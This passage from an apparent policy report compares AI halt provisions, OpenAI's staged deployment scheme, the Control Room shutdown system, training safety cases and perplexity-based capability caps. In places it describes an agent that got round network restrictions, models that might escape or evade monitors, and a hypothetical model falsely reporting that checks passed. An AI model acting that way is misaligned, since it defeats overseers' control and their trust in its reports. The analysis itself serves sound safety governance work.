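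A power to halt only a model's release would still put some pressure on a company, because the company couldn't sell the model. That pressure would be weakest on a company that valued the model mainly for speeding up its own research. A test just before release could also come after months of the internal use that most needed checking. Even an explicit power over internal use would not stop training unless the law covered training too.

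### The case against wider coverage

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep internal work secret. A report might reveal a new training method or tell competitors months in advance that a stronger model is coming. Charnock and colleagues also worry that news of a company moving computing power to its own research could push rivals to do the same. Details of monitoring could help an attacker, or a misaligned model that reads them, avoid detection.

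They propose publishing general summaries, delaying sensitive details, and giving the rest to regulators or trusted auditors in confidence. This would protect most trade secrets, but a government office that held records of every developer's security weaknesses would be an attractive target for spies. Summaries are safer for a regulator to store but harder to check.

Reporting also takes staff and computing power away from other work. Charnock and colleagues suggest running important benchmarks after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner, and note that companies already run many of them before releases. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold exempts smaller companies from most of its duties, but California's legislature acknowledged that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in future and that it might then need another law.

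Candid reports can embarrass a company too. Charnock and colleagues accept that confidentiality can't fully remove this problem, because a regulator may still be alarmed by what it reads. A company that looks hard for misbehaviour will have more to report than one that barely looks, so a regulator that punishes every disclosure would discourage companies from looking.

The most difficult objection is practical. The same piece of work can be research, testing and everyday use at once, and Kwon and Casper warn that badly drawn rules could burden harmless research. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company makes 20 changes a day to its internal models, or 1,800 in 90 days. If an inspector needed two hours to review each change, the reviews would take 3,600 hours, which would occupy about seven full-time inspectors for one company. Many of the changes would be trivial, and researchers would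 have to wait for approval.

Other industries show that officials can oversee work before a product reaches the public. Kwon and Casper point to American nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site, and to drug companies, which submit their trial plans before testing begins. AI models change much more often than reactors or trial plans, so inspectors could not approve every experiment in the same way, but they could examine a company's logs and investigate how it handled alarms. OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to disprove a serious security alert. An outside regulator is unlikely to decide that quickly, but it could check afterwards whether the staff had paused when they should have.

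## Should responses depend on deployment context instead of risk category?

Anthropic's first safety policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, divided dangers by whether anyone had to be using the model, rather than into misuse and misalignment. Deployment risks came from active use by customers or malicious staff, while containment risks came from merely possessing a powerful model. Anthropic's examples of containment risk were someone stealing a model and using it to make weapons of mass destruction, and a model escaping by itself during internal use. Protections against deployment risks governed when Anthropic could deploy a model, and protections against containment risks governed when it could train one.

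Stealing a model to make a weapon is misuse and a model's escape is misalignment, but Anthropic treated both as reasons to stop training. It also grouped malicious employees with malicious customers. This approach handles several cases where the rule of thumb fails. Its weak point was internal use, which Anthropic had to split between its two kinds of risk. An employee misusing a model counted as a deployment risk, while a model escaping from the same employee's computer counted as a containment risk.

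### Three ways to choose a response

A framework can base its responses on risk category. The company tests a model for each kind of harm, and if a result is above a threshold, it responds as it decided in advance, regardless of what it is doing with the model. The rule of thumb is the simplest version. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a graded version, where the category determines the test and the level determines whether release or development has to wait.

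A framework can instead base its responses on deployment context, meaning who can use a model, with what tools and access, in how many copies and under what monitoring. Each change that gives the model more users, more access or less supervision has its own conditions, which the model must meet first. These conditions are the same whether the model's most dangerous skill is hacking or biology. If the model fails them, the developer keeps the current deployment or returns to the previous, more restricted one.

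A framework based on both deployment context and risk category starts with a proposed use, lists the pathways to harm that use creates, and sets a condition for each. A model could then meet every condition for a public chatbot but fail one for writing its developer's training code.

Safety cases already tend to depend on deployment context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties them to deployment "in a given context". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats both releasing a system to certain users and applying it to certain real-world tasks as deployment, so the same weights might need several arguments. The paper also expects developers to be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop.

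### OpenAI's three stages

In November 2026, OpenAI published the clearest example of a scheme based on deployment context. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. The table draws on *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

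| Stage | What the model can reach | Why the danger changes | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no live internet | The model has not finished its safety training, and nobody reads most of what it does | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages, source code and company infrastructure | The model's actions directly affect the systems that OpenAI runs on | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
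| External deployment | Whatever customers connect to it | Users and tasks multiply, and some users want to cause harm | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It puts three barriers around a model: a sandbox that limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine that separates the work from the computer it runs on, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break through these barriers. Most of that isolation is gone once staff start using a model for ordinary work, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk.

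A central system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It acts on the systems that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include an off switch in an experiment. If Control Room fails, the output of frontier research models stops too. But a person or an automatic rule still has to give the instruction. When an agent got round its network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI's monitors detected it within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI says a monitor that detects a model on the internet now pauses the work automatically.

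The scheme still uses risk categories. Before staff can use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily monitors can read its intentions. It also installs the same classifiers against hacking and biological misuse that the public version has, which reduces the advantage a malicious employee would have over a customer. After release, investigators look separately for users involved in hacking, biological weapons or unauthorised copying of the model's abilities, and for misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI also rates its models by category. In November it rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for hacking and High for biology and self-improvement, EconoTimes reported.

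The relationship between the ratings and the stages is not yet settled. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI considered the framework behind the ratings outdated. If a rating required a halt but a stage review allowed work to continue, staff would need to know which to follow.

### Safety cases for a training run

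The research stage covers training, and OpenAI's September guidelines set out how a company should prepare and review the safety documentation for a reinforcement learning run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes this process in detail.

1. The training team writes a safety argument covering alignment training, isolation and monitoring.
2. Someone else writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
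3. Senior leaders review the argument, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
5. If somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company carries out a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

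The vetoes make it harder for one enthusiastic executive to push a run through. If three reviewers worked independently and each had an even chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one would spot it seven times in eight. In practice they read the same document, work for the same company and know the consequences of a delay, so the real figure is probably lower. OpenAI wants to make a run's leaders answerable for its safety argument in their performance reviews, which would give them a personal reason to get it right. OpenAI would also let auditors see enough to check the argument.

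OpenAI acknowledges that its documents don't yet meet the standard of other industries. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings unplanned behaviour. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, can rely on the same physics when they design a new wing.

The guidelines also cover effects that remain after a run stops. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), OpenAI thinks a company should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model's output, for example as training data or as grades for another model's answers, so that it can remove the output's influence. If the company can't trace the output, a fault can persist after the model that caused it is no longer in use.

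### What each response can reach

The table compares five responses with five pathways. It assumes that the model already exists, which is when companies usually discover a problem.

| Response | Misuse by outsiders | Misuse by insiders | Theft | Misaligned action inside | Misaligned action after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training | The existing model is as useful to them as before | The existing model is as useful to them as before | Thieves can take the existing model but not a stronger one | Ends actions during the run, but not during other work | The released version keeps running |
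| Stop internal use | No effect | Ends it, unless staff can still reach the weights | No effect on stored weights | Ends it outside training and tests | No effect |
| Limit release | Reduces or ends it | No effect | Closes any route through partners | No effect | Reduces or ends it |
| Secure the weights | Little effect on use of the product | Fewer staff can copy or retrain the model | Reduces it | Makes it harder for the model to copy itself out | Little effect |
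| Delete the weights | Ends it, except through downloaded copies | Ends it, unless someone kept a copy | Ends further theft, but not use of a stolen copy | Ends it, but not its effects on later models | Ends it, except in downloaded copies |

Stopping training does not fully close any of the five pathways. OpenAI held back its large training runs for future versions of Astra in August, but Astra already existed, and delaying later versions could not remove Astra's hacking ability.

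A stop still prevents the danger from growing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has a 2% chance each year of having its weights stolen. Theft of its current model would cause 100 units of harm, and theft of the next would cause 300. The expected harm is 6 units a year if the company trains the next model and 2 if it stops training. If it first halves the chance of theft, the expected harm falls to 3 units a year with training and 1 without.

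On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the security of the weights and the quality of the model's alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted it. The same delay was thus meant to guard against both misalignment and misuse by anyone who stole the model.

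Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The wait applies only to this kind of internal use, through which a hidden fault could spread to a successor. It gives staff time to look for such a fault but doesn't require them to reach any particular conclusion before it ends.

### A combined rule

The following rule is an illustration of a framework based on both context and pathway. No company has adopted it.

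1. Before a company trains a model, uses it internally, offers it to partners or releases it widely, it must identify the pathways to harm that this context opens. Theft is always among them, because every context requires the company to hold the weights.
2. For each open pathway, the company must have an adequate argument that the risk is acceptably low.
3. If the argument on any pathway fails, the company withdraws from that context, or does not enter it. It can still work in any context where all the arguments hold.
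4. If the company cannot defend even holding the weights, it stops training and either moves them to much stronger security or deletes them.

Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as "adequate". The closest match in a published framework is the automated research row of Anthropic's policy, which calls for separate arguments about users and thieves, about insiders, and about the model itself. The argument about insiders must cover internal tools that have fewer restrictions than the public product. The argument about the model must allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic requires all of these arguments at a capability threshold, whereas the combined rule would require each one whenever a deployment context opened the pathway it addresses.

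Some of these arguments can be short. Anthropic expects the first arguments about sabotage to be fairly simple and to rest on what a model cannot do. The argument for a small model that cannot complete a ten-minute task unaided might take a page, while the argument for a model that writes most of a company's code would have to be much longer.

A company also needs a limit on the total risk across pathways, because that total can be too high even when the argument for each pathway is adequate. If the company accepts a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe on each of five independent pathways, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year is 4.9%.

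### Three test cases

The details of these cases are invented. In the first, a company has an unreleased model that could guide an expert in making a dangerous pathogen, and its security would stop a criminal gang but not a foreign intelligence agency. In the second, a company has a model that is exceptionally good at hacking, and only staff can use it. In the third, a company is about to release a model that sometimes reports that a check passed when it never ran the check.

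| Case | Response based on category | Response based on context | Response under the combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology model exposed to theft | Withhold release and continue development | Apply the conditions for research | Stop training, and secure or delete the weights |
| Hacking model used by staff | Withhold release, stop development or both | Apply the conditions for internal use | End the internal uses in which the model could defeat its monitors |
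| Mildly misaligned model | Stop development | Apply the conditions for release | Release it for low-stakes uses, keep it out of safety research and train it further |

The biology model passes the test for outside misuse because outsiders can't use it, and the company may also have a good argument about misuse by staff. But the model fails the test for theft. The weights can be stolen wherever they are kept, so the company can't solve the problem by switching to a safer use and must secure or delete them.

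Suppose the company did not act in time and the agency copied the model. None of the five responses affects the stolen copy. If the company deletes its own copy, it removes a second target, but it can no longer use that copy to find out what the thieves can now do and tell health authorities what to prepare for. Keeping one copy offline might be better. The theft also disproves the security argument for the company's other models behind the same defences. Training a stronger model behind those defences would have to stop until the company had fixed them, much as OpenAI's guidelines would require a pause in every run that relied on a faulty assumption.

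Suppose the company with the hacking model vets its users, runs classifiers on their requests and encrypts the weights, and that its arguments on insiders and theft hold. But its monitoring system runs on the same network as the model, so the model could break into it. The argument on misaligned action therefore fails for ordinary internal work. Staff can keep testing the model in isolation, as long as the isolation doesn't depend on software the model can also break. They can regain normal access once the company has moved its monitors to separate machines.

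A rule based only on context might also have kept this model out of internal use, but the company would have learned less from it about what to repair. Neither more refusals nor better security for the weights would help.

The mildly misaligned model shows why audience size is a poor guide to risk. If it gives a false report once in 1,000 tasks and the public gives it 10 million programming tasks a day, it will produce 10,000 false reports daily, but many users will find out when their program crashes. If the company has the model analyse 5,000 safety experiments, about five of the findings will be false. If staff repeat one analysis in ten, they will most likely miss at least four of the five, and the company may build on those results for years.

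Under the combined rule, the company could release the model to the public for everyday programming while refusing to use it for its own safety research. Customers with similarly important work, such as a rival developer or a hospital, would need their own safeguards or a different model. Training should continue, even though the rule of thumb is to stop development, because the company would correct the fault through further training.

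This result depends on the fault really being mild. If nobody knows why the model gives false reports, its test record is evidence about false reports in similar tasks and little else. The same tendency might cause worse behavior when the model has more access. A cautious company would first deploy the model to customers who give it little access, or wait.

### What context captures, and what it misses

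Looking at context is useful because a model's exposure can change while its test scores stay the same. A company that connects a chatbot to its source code creates a new danger without making the model more capable. Anthropic's usage threshold accounts for this by depending partly on how heavily a company relies on a model.

A company can also base its response on deployment context when nobody knows what kind of problem it faces. If a model falsifies a safety test, the company can end the model's access to safety tests before finding out whether an employee planted the behaviour. Some failures also fall outside every category the company thought to test. OpenAI paused staff access to its model for long tasks without first having to categorise the unexpected failures.

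But a company controls a model's context only while it controls the model. After a theft, the main remaining limit on the harm is the model's capabilities. A scheme based only on the contexts a company had chosen would treat a well-guarded chatbot the same as a well-guarded model with expert knowledge of pathogens, although the theft of the pathogen model would be far worse. That is reason enough to keep capability tests.

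The label "internal" is also easy to apply too broadly. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees and 2,000 contractors, and 40 partner firms each let 500 people try its early models. If the company calls all of this internal testing, 25,000 people can use a model that has never had a release review. The label "research" has the same problem. OpenAI says that at the research stage it might have a team of 10,000 agents work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids, and it cites such projects as a reason for stricter controls on research. A company with looser controls could use the same label to run a very large operation under rules meant for small experiments. Counting users, copies and permissions would be more reliable than going by the name of the stage.

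A sequence of stages also suggests that each step outward is riskier than the one before. That is often true of misuse, but a misaligned model can be more dangerous in internal use because of what it can access there. A company that asks only whether a model is ready for the next stage may never consider whether a released model should stop helping to train its successor.

Finally, the safeguards against misuse, theft and misalignment differ even within one deployment context, so staff who knew only that a model was used internally would not know which safeguards to work on.

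### The case for keeping categories

Risk categories are easier to test and announce than deployment contexts. A biologist can design a test of whether a model helps with pathogens, run it on every new model and compare the results over time. A company can publish the threshold years ahead, before it has a finished product to sell and a launch date to meet. Outsiders can understand what the company has promised, even if they may not be able to check the test result.

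The combined rule requires much more work. Five contexts and five pathways could require up to 25 arguments for each model, although a company could skip the pathways that a context rules out. A company that produced 20 significant versions a year could need as many as 500 arguments, compared with 80 tests under a scheme with four categories. A safety team that had to write 500 arguments a year would copy many of them from the year before. Anthropic suggests that one analysis might cover a broad class of models, which would cut the number considerably but could let an unusual model pass based on evidence from other models in its class.

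Basing responses on deployment context also gives a company more room to persuade itself that a use is safe enough. A category threshold can be ambiguous, as Anthropic found with biology, but an argument that a particular use is safe enough involves judgment at every step. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different views of what a good risk assessment is. It would prefer that third parties decide which developers must provide arguments and which arguments are adequate. In OpenAI's scheme, the company makes those decisions itself, overseen by a committee of its foundation's board.

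These are good reasons to keep categories as a list of things to test for, but weaker reasons to let a category decide what to stop. A company can run a biology test just as easily if a bad result leads it to examine its security as well as its product.

### Limits on general capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*. These limits would not depend on risk category or deployment context, but they could rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient.

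Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. As a model reads a passage, it assigns a probability to each word that actually comes next. Its loss, *L*, is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, and its perplexity is *e*^*L*. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and one that gave every correct word one in three would have a perplexity of 3, which is better. Eight days earlier, Pachocki (2026) had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that perplexity could let developers compare their models and agree on safety standards. He published OpenAI's own figures although they would help its competitors.

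Such a limit would take effect before a more capable model existed, when stopping training does the most good. It would cover every pathway at once, since a model that nobody has trained can't be stolen, misused or misaligned. A company also wouldn't have to decide whether a given skill was a misuse or misalignment problem.

The proposal leaves out most of what a halt provision needs. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, it doesn't give the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or say what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That condition is aimed at misalignment, and a company could meet it while its weights remained easy to steal. The limit can't bind anyone until it has a number, but because it would move only when safeguards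 improve, it would then bind a company whose safeguards did not. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title, therefore goes too far in calling the whole proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first phase, in which it learns to predict text. But he thinks a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game and push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

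Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and teaches a model to solve problems, write code and behave well. The loss figure doesn't reflect this training, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how well they hack and how readily they refuse to. Those differences matter for both misuse and misalignment. Pushing developers towards reinforcement learning would also have a drawback, since OpenAI now thinks developers should have to write a safety argument for this kind of training.

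One estimate suggests that a limit on perplexity would leave out about half of capability gains. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov scored open-weight reasoning models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the frontier were gaining 10 points a year, a cap on perplexity would still allow about 5 points, and perhaps as many as 7.5.

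Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, and isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. The slowdown might be smaller, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would presumably put more effort into everything else. Progress at half the speed would still give companies more time to improve their monitoring and security. But the first limit would do nothing about the danger from Astra unless it were low enough to rule out existing models.
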